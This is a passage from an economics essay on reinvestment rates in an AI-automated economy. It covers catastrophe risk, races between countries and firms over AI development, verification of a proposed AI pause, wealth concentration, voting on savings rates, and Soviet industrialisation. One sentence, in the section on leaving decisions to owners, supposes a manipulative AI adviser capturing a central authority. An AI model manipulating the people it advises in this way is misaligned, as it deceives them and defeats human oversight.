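In their models, danger rises with consumption and falls with spending on safety. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they move more output into safety, and the danger first rises and then falls. Growiec and Prettner add that in a later version of the model, humanity avoids extinction only if the share of output it spends on safety instead of consumption approaches 100% fast enough.

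Suppose the example economy becomes safe once it is 16 times larger, and that until then there is a 0.5% chance of extinction every year. At 8% growth the dangerous period lasts 35 years and the total risk is 16%. At 16% growth it lasts 17 years and the risk is 8%. But if the danger comes from each new advance, with a 1% chance of extinction per doubling, the total risk is about 4% at either speed.

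Speed therefore helps only against dangers that build up with time, such as the risk that somebody misuses an existing technology. Speed makes things worse if safety research takes time, as Gan assumes it partly does. The argument also relies on people spending their new wealth on safety. It is a good reason not to stop at a dangerous point, but a weak reason to rush to build AI systems that nobody knows how to control.

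### Rivalry between countries

So far one planner has chosen for everyone. If one of two equal countries reinvests 40% and the other 80%, the second has more than four times as much capital after 20 years, and perhaps a much stronger army. Fear of that outcome can make both reinvest more than either wants. (Households can also race to save, as "Leaving the decision to owners" explains.)

Suppose countries A and B both start like the example economy, with ρ = 4% and η = 2. People in each country also care about their power relative to the other, and value a 10% lead in capital as much as 10% more consumption. Each country reinvests either 40% or 60%. The table shows each country's total shortfall from the highest possible wellbeing.

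| | B reinvests 40% | B reinvests 60% |
|---|---|---|
| A reinvests 40% | A 0.69, B 0.69 | A 1.04, B 0.63 |
| A reinvests 60% | A 0.63, B 1.04 | A 0.78, B 0.78 |

A and B are each better off reinvesting 60% whatever the other does, so both do, and neither gains a lead. Each ends up as badly off as if both had reinvested 40% and its consumption were 11% lower every year. If people care half as much about relative power, both countries reinvest 52%. If η is 1, rivalry raises the rate from 80% to 90%, which halves consumption in the first year.

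The stakes are higher still because a catastrophe in one country can destroy both. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models two countries that can each pause or advance their AI programmes. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Each country's payoff is 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both advance. If only one advances, its payoff is 3.2 because it gains control over the other, whose payoff is 0.6. These numbers are illustrative, but they have the same structure as the table above. Both countries would be better off if both paused than if both advanced, but without an agreement both advance.

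Restraint by one country alone can raise the overall risk of catastrophe. In Gan's scenario, a limit on risk in the leading country lowers its own programme's chance of causing a catastrophe from 75% to 65%. But the follower catches up during the most dangerous stage, and the chance that either programme causes one rises from 80% to 97%.

Competition between companies has similar effects. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) estimates a 75% chance of catastrophe if AI companies race and 5.8% if they follow a common rule. If the chance of catastrophe under racing is instead 25%, the common rule lowers it to 3.8%.

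Shared danger can also encourage restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety improves at a steady pace. If the danger of getting too far ahead of safety is small, both firms always race. If it is moderate, they may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is large enough, racing forever is no longer a stable outcome, and the firms can hold back without an agreement because each would rather survive. Fudenberg and Koh think this might also apply to the United States and China. In the model, restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their latest systems, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

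### What an agreement would need to verify

A promise to reinvest less is easy to break in secret. The AI Futures Project has proposed that the United States and China pause the most advanced AI development, with inspectors counting chips and auditing data centres. Each side would declare its computing power, run large training jobs only in audited facilities and make its research transparent.

Inspectors would also have to check what the computers are used for. A country could report a new data centre as consumption because it provides free AI services, and later switch it to research. Gan's paper on safety research notes that cloud companies can tell whether a customer is training a model or using one, but that it is harder to tell safety research from capabilities research. An agreement that exempts safety spending from its limits would need inspectors who can tell the two kinds of research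 apart.

Imperfect inspection can be enough to remove the incentive to cheat. In Gan's two-country game, a country that cheats gets a payoff of 3.2 if it succeeds and 1.0 if its rival discovers the cheating in time to respond. A 32% chance of discovery lowers the average payoff from cheating to 2.5, the same as from keeping the agreement. A defence minister may find this inadequate, because a country that cheated would still succeed about two times in three.

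Discovery also has to come early enough to be useful. At the start of a pause, a follower that cheats needs 12 months to catch up with the leader. Both countries keep adding chips, so after two years it needs less than six. Inspections then have to be more frequent, and with Gan's numbers they cost more than the agreement is worth after about 19 months. Halving the cost of inspections extends the agreement to nearly 32 months, while doubling it means the agreement never starts. Committing both sides to the same amount of safety research extends the agreement to about 25 months.

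How fast computing power grows matters just as much. If it doubles every three months instead of every six, the agreement lasts only 11 months. A pause in AI research is therefore easier to maintain if countries also limit how much they reinvest in chips and data centres.

### Research, energy and land

The example economy earns 20% on its capital at any size, but the return on research, at least, probably falls with scale. Gan assumes that quadrupling the computing power for AI research only doubles its speed, so doubling the computing power raises the speed by 41%. The 80% path would then make much less extra progress over the 40% path than the formula suggests. However, Farboodi and colleagues show that falling returns to data need not stop growth if capital keeps accumulating.

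Land and natural resources could lower the return on all capital. Trammell and Korinek see no sign that natural resources' share of income, now below 5%, is rising much. If it settles at 5%, a thousandfold increase in capital lowers the return in the example economy from 20% to about 14%. With ρ = 4% and η = 2, the formula for the best reinvestment rate then gives about 36% instead of 40%. If the share were 20%, the return would fall to 5% and the best reinvestment rate to about 10%.

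With a fixed factor like land, lasting growth again requires better technology, but slow progress can be enough. Trammell and Korinek calculate that long-run growth equals the rate of technological progress divided by the fixed factor's share of income. With a 5% share, progress of 0.4% a year sustains growth of 8%. A resource that nothing else can replace is a harder limit, because its share of income rises until growth stops.

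Energy might eventually be such a resource. Trammell and Korinek don't expect a hard limit in the foreseeable future, since human energy use is equal to less than a five-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the Earth's surface. But if energy use grew as fast as output, it would equal that solar energy in about 106 years on the 40% path and 53 years on the 80% path, which is within the lifetime of many people alive today.

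### What GATE and DICE-AI recommend

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an interactive model of the world economy, combines several of these limits. A planner in the model chooses how much to save, and how to divide investment between computing, research and other capital, to maximise discounted consumption. Users can change the assumptions about energy, the physical limits of chips, fixed resources and how hard it is to automate work. GATE calculates a path of investment for each set of assumptions, so the recommended rate depends on them.

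GATE also includes the cost of expanding too quickly, which the example economy ignores. In a common version, doubling the speed of expansion quadruples the waste. If growing by 8% wastes 1 unit a year, growing by 16% wastes 4. Growing by 8% then takes 9 of the example economy's 20 units of output, and growing by 16% takes all 20 and leaves nothing to consume. These costs are a strong reason to raise the reinvestment rate gradually.

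One optional setting in GATE makes the planner uncertain about how much computing power automation requires, which would probably discourage spending on AI. Another makes the planner ignore some of the benefits that research brings to people who didn't pay for it, as private investors do, so investment falls below the level that would be best for society. GATE leaves out technological progress outside AI, and it models AI progress as the result of more computing power and better algorithms, with no separate role for data.

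DICE-AI adds AI to DICE, Nordhaus's model of climate and the economy. Ye, Tol and Wang (2026) use it in *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* to calculate the best share of output to invest in AI in 2100.

| | Little climate policy | Warming limited to 2°C |
|---|---|---|
| AI has modest effects, like earlier computing | 3.3% | 3.7% |
| AI has effects like the Industrial Revolution | 5.1% | 12.7% |

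These figures can't be compared with the example economy's 40%, because they cover only AI investment and assume much slower growth. Even in the second row, income per person grows by only 4.1% a year in 2100, versus 1.8% without AI.

In the model, limiting warming raises the best level of AI investment, even though AI uses so much energy, because climate damage lowers the future return on AI capital. AI adds 0.1°C to warming by 2100 in the modest case and 0.8°C in the other. With little climate policy, the resulting damage cancels between a fifth and a quarter of AI's economic benefits. With the best carbon tax, climate costs cancel less than 4% of the benefits in either case, so a government that plans to reinvest heavily in AI has good reason to cut emissions at the same time.

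## Leaving the decision to owners

In market economies, private owners already make most of the choices that add up to a reinvestment rate. The simplest plan for an automated economy is to continue to let the machines' owners decide how much of their income to reinvest.

### The case for owners

The best-known argument for leaving the decision to owners comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek, who wrote in 1945 that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people and that no planning office could collect it. The owner of a robot repair shop knows that customers are waiting three weeks and that a second shop would be profitable. A family knows that a grandmother is ill and that it needs to spend more this year. Prices let people act on such facts without explaining them to an official.

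Owners also normally have the right to sell their property, use it or live on the income from it, and a law that fixed their reinvestment rate would take away part of that freedom. In the example economy, one family's saving doesn't lower other families' earnings, because the return stays at 20% however much capital exists.

Leaving the choice to owners also avoids creating a single authority that lobbyists, a dictator or a manipulative AI adviser could capture. If one owner among millions makes a mistake, the others lose very little.

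Owners could choose the planner's saving rate on their own. If every family had a pure time preference of 4% and a curvature of 2, each would follow the Keynes–Ramsey rule and save 40%. This requires each family to receive the whole return on its saving and bear all of its costs.

Leaving the decision to owners can still work when wages fall, if people own enough. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect full automation to make wages collapse, perhaps below subsistence, but to leave most people much better off because they also earn income from investments.

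Hayek's argument is much stronger on what to build than on how much to reinvest overall. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel point out that a state could own all the capital and still leave production to competing AI entrepreneurs, each watching only the prices and local facts that matter to its own business. The total to reinvest depends largely on how people value the future, which nobody can learn from local facts about a single business.

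In the example economy, technology fixes the interest rate at 20%. If everyone became more patient, they would save more and the economy would grow faster, but the interest rate wouldn't change. So the rate in this economy doesn't measure how much people value the future, although supporters of markets sometimes say that interest rates do, since people lend only if the interest makes up for waiting.

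### Two families who save at different rates

If families differ in patience, those differences determine over time which families set the rate. Ramsey considered this case at the end of his 1928 paper and concluded that society would split into two classes, "the thrifty enjoying bliss and the improvident at the subsistence level".

Becker (1980), in *On the Long-Run Steady State in a Simple Dynamic Model of Equilibrium*, proved that the most patient family ends up owning all the capital in an economy with workers, where more capital means a lower return. Suppose one family has a pure time preference of 3% and another 5%, and neither can borrow. Both save while the return is high. Once it falls below 5%, the less patient family would rather spend its savings than keep them, while the other keeps saving until the return reaches 3%. At that point the patient family owns every machine, the other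 lives on its wages, and neither wants to change anything.

Becker's proof covers only this final state. Mitra and Sorger (2013), in *On Ramsey's conjecture*, showed that if families can adjust their saving continuously, the most patient one owns everything after a finite time, whatever each family had at the start. They also proved that this outcome is efficient, meaning that total consumption couldn't be higher at one time without being lower at another.

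Truman Bewley showed in 1982 that if people can borrow freely against future income, everyone except the most patient eventually consumes nothing. Anyone who plans to give people a share of the machines should therefore consider whether to let them sell or mortgage it.

In the example economy the return never falls, so the result is less harsh. Suppose two families start with 50 units of capital each, and one saves 80% of its income while the other saves 40%.

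| | Capital, family saving 80% | Capital, family saving 40% | First family's share | Reinvestment rate of the economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 0 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 60% |
| Year 10 | 221 | 108 | 67% | 67% |
| Year 20 | 973 | 233 | 81% | 72% |
| Year 50 | 83,500 | 2,350 | 97% | 79% |

The income of the family that saves less grows 47-fold over 50 years, and it consumes more than the thrifty family until year 16. But it loses influence over the economy's reinvestment rate, which rises from 60% to 79% although neither family changes its habits. When owners set the rate, it is an average of their saving rates weighted by wealth, and those who save most hold a growing share of the wealth.

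One family can save more than another without being more patient. Both could have a pure time preference (ρ) of 4%, with a utility curvature (η) of 1 for the thriftier family and 2 for the other. In Becker's model, families eventually stop getting richer, so curvature makes no difference in the long run. When growth continues, wealth goes to the family with the highest optimal growth rate, (r − ρ)/η, where r is the rate of return.

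Becker's harsher result could hold again if land or energy became scarce enough to lower the return on capital to, say, 5%. Families with a pure time preference above 5% would then start to spend down their capital, and they would have no wages to fall back on.

An owner that never consumes would eventually outgrow all the others. Suppose a fund owns 1 of the 100 units, its rules forbid payouts, and everyone else saves 40%. The fund grows by 20% a year and the rest by 8%, so by year 44 the fund owns more than half of all capital. The economy's reinvestment rate would rise towards 100%. Everyone else's consumption would still grow by 8% a year, but it would be a shrinking share of the economy's output.

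Such funds are plausible. Trammell and Patel expect families to make more use of trusts that stop descendants from spending quickly, and think AI agents may be easier to bind to a rule than people are. American foundations must spend 5% of their assets a year, but if they earned a 20% return, they could still reinvest three quarters of their income.

### Whether automation removes the check on inequality

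Trammell and Patel's December 2025 essay starts from the economist Thomas Piketty's argument in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that wealth tends to concentrate because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because accumulation used to limit itself. Extra machines lowered the return on capital and raised wages. They compare capital to water in a desert where a few people own all the oases. One owner who digs another well earns more, but if all of them dig, water becomes so cheap that their combined income falls and everyone else benefits.

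Full automation ends this, since new machines no longer need workers to operate them. Trammell and Patel argue that if everyone then had the same saving rate, return and tax rate, and nobody suffered a sudden loss of wealth, income inequality would settle at a very high level. They illustrate this with a Gini coefficient of 0.95, where 0 means everyone has the same income and 1 means one person has it all. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Differences in saving and returns would push inequality higher.

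Investors earn different returns. Private companies, which most small savers can't invest in, hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. If two families in the example economy both save 40% but one earns 20% and the other 15%, the first will have about 2.5 times as much capital after 50 years. Trammell and Patel don't expect investing talent to matter for long, because people with the same budget will be able to buy equally good AI advice. They expect wealth to end up with those who start rich, save most, take the right amount of risk and can bind themselves and their heirs to continue.

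Share ownership is already concentrated. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the publicly traded shares that households hold, and the next 9% own another 39%. About 42% of Americans own no shares. If shareholders set the reinvestment rate, roughly a tenth of the population would be choosing it from the first day.

Wages have also helped families and countries with little capital catch up. A family that wasted its inheritance could work, and a poor country could grow quickly by putting its workers together with modern equipment. Neither could catch up this way if machines did all the work. Trammell and Patel therefore propose a progressive global tax on capital (see "Turning the decision into taxes, funds and payout rules").

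The economist Brian Albrecht doubts that capital would accumulate forever. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he finds it plausible that capital's share of income will rise a great deal, perhaps to 70% or 80%. But for the share to approach 100% while people still earn wages, the return on a new machine must stay above depreciation plus whatever savers require for waiting, however many machines already exist. AI hardware goes out of date quickly, so Albrecht suggests 30% for depreciation and 3% for waiting, which means a machine would have to earn 33% a year before depreciation. He calls an economy in which labour receives nothing a "knife-edge".

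"Knife-edge" seems too strong, because any return above the hurdle is enough. Obsolescence also lowers the value of last year's chips because this year's do more for the same money, which makes new chips a better investment. But Albrecht is right that the whole argument requires returns to hold up at levels of capital nobody has seen.

Albrecht's alternative limits inequality less than it seems to. He looks at how income divides between labour and capital, not at who owns the capital. If accumulation stops because the return has fallen to what savers require, the economy has reached the state Becker described, in which the most patient families end up with all the capital and collect the 70% or 80% of income that goes to it.

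The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their premises but thinks the premises are absurd. Trammell and Patel assume that people will keep owning the capital and controlling the AI systems, and that people's property claims will survive when machines are far more capable than they are. Mowshowitz expects AI systems to earn the best returns and end up with nearly everything if they are allowed to own property, and to find it hard to do business if they are not. He adds that groups that lost their power but kept their wealth have often had that wealth taken from them.

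This objection also weakens the case for letting owners decide. Property rights can justify an owner's choice of reinvestment rate only while some government can and will enforce them, so the decision never rests with owners alone. Mowshowitz doesn't mind if other people own galaxies, provided everyone has plenty and is safe, but he takes seriously the fear that great wealth turns into power.

### Wanting everyone to save more

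Even if wealth stayed evenly spread and everyone wanted the economy to reinvest more, owners might still fail to bring this about. Amartya Sen described this problem in 1961, and Stephen Marglin developed it in 1963.

Imagine a woman who values an extra unit of consumption now at 1 if it goes to her and 0.1 if it goes to a stranger. She values a unit in ten years at 0.2 if it goes to her own child and 0.02 if it goes to a stranger's child. In both cases, the child's unit is worth a fifth as much to her as the adult's. At 20% a year, a unit invested now becomes 6.2 units in ten years. Suppose taxes pass half of that to other people's children.

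If she saves a unit on her own, she gains 3.1 × 0.2 + 3.1 × 0.02, or about 0.68. This is less than the 1 she gives up, so she spends the unit. If everyone saves an extra unit, her child receives 6.2 units, half from her saving and half from everyone else's, which are worth 1.24 to her. She also approves of the effect on each stranger's family, because she counts the stranger's loss as 0.1 and the gain to the stranger's child as 0.124.

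She would therefore vote for a law that made everyone save more, but would not save more without one, and these choices are consistent. Sen called this the isolation paradox, and in *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967) he distinguished it from the assurance problem, in which people will gladly save if they trust others to do the same. A credible promise solves the assurance problem, but the isolation paradox needs enforcement because each person does best by spending while the others save.

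Robinson (1990), in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost Benefit Analysis*, reports the common view that a democratic government should discount the future as its citizens do in their private decisions. Marglin agreed that a government should serve the preferences of its present citizens, but pointed out that their private saving doesn't reveal what they want to do together.

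The paradox becomes more serious as more of the return goes to other people's families. If taxes took nothing, the woman's unit would be worth 1.24 to her and she would save it without any law. In an economy with workers, part of the return goes to others because extra machines raise their wages. That doesn't happen in an AK economy, but others can still benefit in different ways, such as by copying a competitor's research. Taxes on machine income would also pass part of the return to others, so a government that taxed owners heavily to support everyone else would have good reason to reinvest part of the revenue itself.

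### Racing to get ahead

Owners may also save too much if each wants to be richer than the others. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that expect AI to replace all human workers at some unknown date. The wages people used to earn then go to whoever controls the AI systems, and richer households control more of those systems. In the main version, a household that is 10% richer on that date gets 10% more AI labour, so every household has a reason to be richer than the others by then.

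Households start competing for future AI labour long before the technology arrives, because owning machines gives them a claim on it. Bonds give no such claim, so they must pay much more before anyone will hold them. One-year interest rates start at 9.85% if households believe the AI forecasts of the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and at 16.34% if they believe the earlier arrival dates forecast on the site Metaculus. If AI labour were shared equally, rates would be about 3%.

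Households also save around 80% of output at first. Without the race, they would run down their capital for the first 5 to 12 years, expecting to be rich later. All the households start equal and save equally, so nobody gets ahead, and Maresca describes the result as a form of prisoner's dilemma. He concedes that the predicted saving is extreme.

The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions about AI. In the model, AI labour replaces human labour one for one and its total never grows, so one household's gain is another's loss. The date of the breakthrough also doesn't depend on how much people save. In reality, savings pay for data centres, which provide more AI labour and may bring the breakthrough forward, so saving that looks futile in the model could benefit everyone. Maresca suggests modelling AI labour as something people can build, but leaves that to later research.

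This race couldn't happen in the example economy, because a family that wanted more AI labour would build more, and its robots would take nothing from its neighbours. The interest rates in Maresca's model are therefore a poor forecast. The mechanism is more believable for things that saving can't create more of, such as the best land and political influence. States compete for relative power in much the same way (see "Adjusting for catastrophe, rivalry and limits to growth").

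Owners save too little when each decides in isolation and too much when they race for relative wealth, and both could happen in the same country. Full automation probably shifts the balance towards too much saving. Owners would keep the gains from investment that now go to workers as higher wages, and relative wealth would matter more because nobody could catch up by working. Owners would also bear only part of the harm if faster growth led to a catastrophe. Heavy taxes on capital would shift the balance back towards too little saving.

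### When machines pay for more machines

Owners have always faced practical limits on the reinvestment rate they could choose, because they needed other people to work, lend and buy. They no longer need to borrow from workers once savings from machine income alone can pay for further automation, a point Edhan and Hellman call breakaway.

In the earlier economy, workers save 10% of their income and owners save 50%. If continued automation costs 5 units a year beyond the cost of replacing worn-out machines, and workers receive 12 of the 20 units of income while owners receive 8, then owners save 4 units and the fifth must come from workers' savings. Breakaway comes when owners receive 10 units, because their savings then cover all 5. Workers still earn half of all income at that point, and production may still depend on them.

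Breakaway can even come from automation that makes the economy poorer. Suppose firms replace workers with machines that are slightly worse at the job, so output falls from 20 units to 19 while owners' income rises to 11. Owners then save 5.5 units, more than enough to pay for the next round of automation. The change has made further automation easier to finance, even though a fall in output would ordinarily be a reason to stop.

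Workers might not notice how much influence they were losing. Edhan and Hellman show that, near full automation, average pay in the remaining human jobs can hold steady or rise while total wages shrink towards zero, because the number of jobs falls at least as fast. They also find that investors who plan ahead and expect wages to fall may start to rely less on workers' savings while those savings are still valuable.

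Customers have influence too, since a business that offends them loses sales. That influence shrinks as workers' share of income falls. In an earlier example, the share fell from half to 5% in 20 years when owners reinvested 80% of the machines' output. The more owners reinvest, the less they depend on other customers, because they can buy chips, robots and power stations from one another. Growth can therefore continue without workers' spending for as long as owners want to expand.

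Edhan and Hellman classify savings by the kind of income they come from, so a nurse whose pension fund owns shares in a robot company counts as partly an owner. People with substantial holdings would keep some influence after breakaway. The large minority who own no shares would have to rely on politics.

Opinions differ on how much political power people would keep if AI systems took over their work. Trammell and Patel discuss the theory that democracy spread because factories gave workers economic power, which implies that it could fade when that power goes. They reply that power can also come from the ability to cause destruction, which may remain widespread, and that with some imagination people could preserve a say for everyone. Mowshowitz expects people's capacity for violence to become as useless as their labour. Carvalho's *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) treats the breakdown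 of democratic institutions under a highly concentrated AI economy as a tail risk, an unlikely but very bad outcome.

Trammell and Patel's reply is not very reassuring, because it is hard to imagine people using the threat of mass destruction to settle something as ordinary as a savings rate. Voting would be a better way to settle it, if votes still counted. Widely spread ownership protects a country against capture, but that protection is gone once one family owns 97% of the capital, since whoever controlled that family or its AI systems would control the reinvestment rate. Voters who want ownership to stay dispersed can insist on it most effectively while owners still need them as workers, savers and customers.

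## Giving the decision to voters, governments or trustees

Voters could choose the reinvestment rate themselves. If they choose between fixed rates, the median voters, meaning those whose favourite rate is in the middle, should get their choice. Suppose everyone expects a 20% return and has a curvature (η) of 2, but a third of voters have a pure time preference (ρ) of 2%, a third 4% and a third 10%. The formula gives them favourite rates of 45%, 40% and 25%. A rate of 40% would win against any higher rate because the people who want 25% would also vote for it, and against any lower rate because the people who want 45% would.

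This works even if voters disagree about curvature. Each voter only needs to have one favourite rate and to like other rates less the further they are from it, which is true in the example economy.

### Voting on a plan for many years

The result does not hold if people vote on a schedule that sets how much to consume in each future year. Boylan and McKelvey (1995), in *Voting over economic plans*, proved that if voters can commit for at least three periods, every possible plan has an altered version that a majority prefers.

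Suppose the three groups start with the plan that suits the 4% voters best, and somebody proposes this amendment.

| | Year 0 | Year 10 | Year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in consumption | +0.01 | −0.124 | +0.383 |

People consume a little more now, cut consumption in year 10 by more than enough to make up for it, and spend the surplus in year 20, which returns the capital stock to its planned path. The 10% voters gain because the extra consumption now is worth more to them than the cut in year 10. The 2% voters gain because the increase in year 20 is worth more to them than the cut. Only the 4% voters lose, so the amendment passes by two to one. The gains and losses are tiny, but somebody could then propose amending the new plan, and so on forever.

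Requiring a larger majority doesn't help much. According to *Political Competition in a Model of Economic Growth*, if every voter discounts at a different rate, any optimal plan would lose to some altered version of itself, either unanimously or with one vote against. Boylan and McKelvey also found that the plans hardest to defeat produce a political business cycle, meaning ups and downs caused by politics rather than by changes in the economy.

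If voters can't commit to future decisions, the median voter's plan wins. This is surprising, because being able to make long-term promises usually helps people plan. The result suggests that a parliament should vote on one number, either every few years or as a permanent rate, rather than pass a law with a different rate for each year. If it wants the rate to fall as AI becomes more capable, it could vote on how fast the rate should fall, which is also one number.

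Majorities can also vote for wasteful investment. Glazer points out in *The Social Discount Rate Under Majority Voting* that public investment changes the price of future goods relative to present ones, and that a majority may gain enough from the new prices to support inefficient projects. This is less of a concern in the example economy, where the return stays at 20% however much people invest.

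### Averaging people who discount differently

Instead of counting votes, a government could try to combine everyone's views into one plan. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) considered methods that respect unanimity, so that if everyone prefers one plan to another, the group does too. They proved that whenever people discount at different rates, any such method either adopts one person's preferences and ignores everyone else's, or produces plans that the group will later want to change.

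The table shows how much a unit of future wellbeing counts when two voters, one with a ρ of 2% and one with a ρ of 10%, have equal weight.

| | Today | Year 20 | Year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter with ρ = 2% | 1 | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Voter with ρ = 10% | 1 | 0.14 | 0.007 |
| Average | 1 | 0.40 | 0.19 |
| Yearly discount rate implied by the average | 6% | 3.3% | 2.1% |

The implied discount rate falls because the impatient voter hardly cares about distant years, so the patient voter's view dominates there. If η is 2, the best plan for this pair in the example economy is to reinvest 38% now and about 43% in year 20. But when year 20 arrives, it is the present, so the pair discounts at 6% again and wants to reinvest 38%, though neither voter's values have changed.

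The two voters could avoid this by always discounting at a compromise rate of 6%, but they would sometimes have to reject projects they both want. For example, a project might add 1 unit of wellbeing now, remove 7 units in 20 years and add 10 units in 40 years. It would be worth 0.8 units to the patient voter and 0.24 to the impatient one, but −0.2 at 6%, so they would have to reject it.

#### Letting the weights change

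Millner and Heal (2016) reply in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* that a group can keep to its plans if its members' weights change over time. The two voters would start with equal weights, but the patient one would have 83% of the weight by year 20 and 98% by year 50.

They explain why this can be fair with a story about twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. Ada is impatient and Bertha is patient, and a planner gives them equal shares. Ten years later Ada has spent most of hers. A planner who ignored the past would give Ada some of Bertha's savings so that their shares were equal again. Most people would find this unfair, because Ada has already enjoyed spending her money.

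The argument is much weaker for a nation. Millner and Heal also imagine a country that finds enough oil to last for generations, where the citizens alive at any time decide how much to extract. An impatient citizen in year 50 may have been born too late to enjoy the early spending, and would then have no reason to accept 2% of the weight. Millner and Heal expect each generation to apply its own weights, which brings back the problem. In the example economy, the argument might work for the first 20 years or so, while most of the people who agreed to the plan are still alive.

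#### Planners who might be wrong

Another reply is that people who take each other's views seriously may agree more than they seem to. In *Non-paternalistic social discounting*, Millner imagines two planners who disagree about ρ and η. If each judges next year's wellbeing by their own values but also gives some weight to how the other would judge it, their views about the distant future converge, because the views mix again each year.

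If the planners with ρ of 2% and 10% each give the other's view 2.5% of the weight each year, both end up discounting distant wellbeing at about 3.8% a year. With a weight of only 0.1%, both end up at about 2.1%, close to the more patient planner's rate.

In *Nondogmatic Social Discounting* (2020), Millner reaches the same conclusion by assuming that planners think they might change their minds. *Nondogmatic Climate Policy* (2022) applies the idea to estimates of the harm done by a ton of carbon dioxide. If planners allow for one change of view every 40 years, the range of their estimates shrinks by a factor of five.

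This is more useful for nuclear waste than for the reinvestment rate, because the planners still disagree about the next few decades, when people would have to make the sacrifice. If the economy is growing, the long-run discount rate they agree on also depends on the lowest curvature (η) that any of them holds. One planner with an η of 1 among a hundred with an η of 2 would determine everyone's long-run rate, and curvature has a large effect on the best reinvestment rate.

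### What people in 76 countries seem to want

Most of the evidence about ρ and η comes from economists, but *The Weitzman premium on the social cost of carbon* (Dong, Tol and Wang, 2025) uses a survey of 79,273 people in 76 countries. It estimates ρ and η for each person and calculates the cost of a ton of carbon emissions according to that person's values.

The results depend heavily on how the answers are combined. The median person's values imply a cost of $7 a ton. The average of everyone's costs is $31, because a minority of patient people have values that imply very high costs. Working out the cost from the average ρ and η gives only $5. A referendum would follow the median, so it would lead to much less climate action than averaging everyone's costs.

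Averaging would be even harder for the reinvestment rate. Some people in the data have an estimated η of zero, and the formula gives no best rate for them. A vote avoids this problem because those people can vote for the highest rate on the ballot.

The estimates also differ by sex and age. Men have an average ρ of 3.1% and η of 2.0, which gives a reinvestment rate of 42% in the example economy. Women's averages are 3.3% and 2.5, which give 33%. Estimates of η rise steadily with age, and those of ρ rise after 65, so older people would tend to want a lower reinvestment rate.

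These figures are weak evidence of what people want their government to do. The survey asked how willing people were to wait for a benefit and to take risks in their own lives. Dong and colleagues turned the answers into values of ρ and η by matching their range to the range among about 200 economists. They derived η from attitudes to risk, so the gap between men and women may mean only that women are more cautious about gambles.

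### People who cannot vote

People who aren't born yet can't vote on the reinvestment rate. To see how this could affect the result, suppose voters care only about their own consumption, don't discount it, have an η of 1, and must choose one permanent rate for the example economy. Someone who expects to live another 15 years would choose 33%, someone with 40 years left 75%, and someone with 60 years left 83%. An older electorate would therefore reinvest less. Someone due to be born in year 20 would want a rate close to 100% until then.

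Real voters care about their children and grandchildren, so the gap is probably smaller. In principle, a government could add up the lifetime wellbeing of everyone who will ever live. Millner and Heal point out that this would require people alive now to set aside their own opinions about how much future people matter. They think living people are more likely to bargain among themselves.

Future people in a fast-growing economy will be much richer anyway, so a democracy doesn't necessarily invest too little. Those future people have a stronger claim to protection from irreversible decisions than to higher investment. A parliament can correct a reinvestment rate of 35% that should have been 45%, but it can't reverse an extinction, and it may be unable to recover ownership of the machines once a few families have it.

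### Soviet industrialisation

Governments have also set the investment rate themselves, and the best-known example is the Soviet Union under Stalin. Investment rose from 8% of output in 1928 to over 20% in the mid-1930s, according to Allen's *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* (2001). Planners also raised the share of machinery and construction that went into making more machinery and buildings, from 7% to 23%. Output grew by 5.8% a year from 1928 to 1940.

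*Was Stalin Necessary for Russia's Economic Development?* (Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues, 2013) compared the Soviet economy under Stalin with an estimate of how the tsarist economy would have developed if it had continued. People lost the equivalent of 24% of their consumption between 1928 and 1940 because of Stalin's policies. People born in 1940 gained the equivalent of 16.5% over their lifetimes, assuming no war. An imaginary person who lived through the whole period from 1928 onwards would have had a net loss equivalent to 1% of consumption.

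About 14 percentage points of the 24% come from the country's low capital stock in 1928, which the investment drive didn't cause. But the calculation leaves out political repression and treats everyone as one average consumer, though the famine mostly killed people in the countryside. A lower ρ could also turn the 1% loss into a gain, which is a reason to distrust this calculation as the only basis for judging a policy that helped to kill millions of people.

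The comparison also depends on which alternative to Stalin's rule is used. If Russia had developed as Japan did, someone born in 1928 would have been about 31% better off than under Stalin. Cheremukhin, Golosov and colleagues (2014) conclude in the revised version of *The Industrialization and Economic Development of Russia* that Soviet industry grew mainly because high production targets undid the effects of tsarist monopolies. Productivity was below its pre-war trend in almost every year. Removing the effects of the monopolies alone would have raised manufacturing output to at least a third above the Soviet level.

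Allen is more favourable to the planners. He estimates that consumption per person rose by about a quarter in the 1930s, and he ranks the Soviet economy second only to Japan's among economies that were poor in 1928. In *A Reassessment of the Soviet Industrial Revolution*, he simulates what each policy contributed. Actual output was 201 billion roubles in 1928 and 345 billion in 1939.

| Simulated policies | Output in 1939, billion roubles |
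|---|---|
| Investment pattern of the 1920s, firms hire only when it is profitable | 241 |
| The same, with investment concentrated on heavy industry | 290 |
| The same, with output targets and easy credit that put the unemployed to work | 348 |
| The same, with collective farms | 365 |

The two sides disagree mostly about what would have happened otherwise. Cheremukhin and colleagues project the tsarist trend forward, while Allen thinks Russia would have stagnated like Latin America or India because wheat prices collapsed between the wars. They agree more about collectivisation, the harshest policy. Allen finds that it added only about 5% to output by 1939, and Cheremukhin and colleagues find that it caused a collapse in farm productivity.

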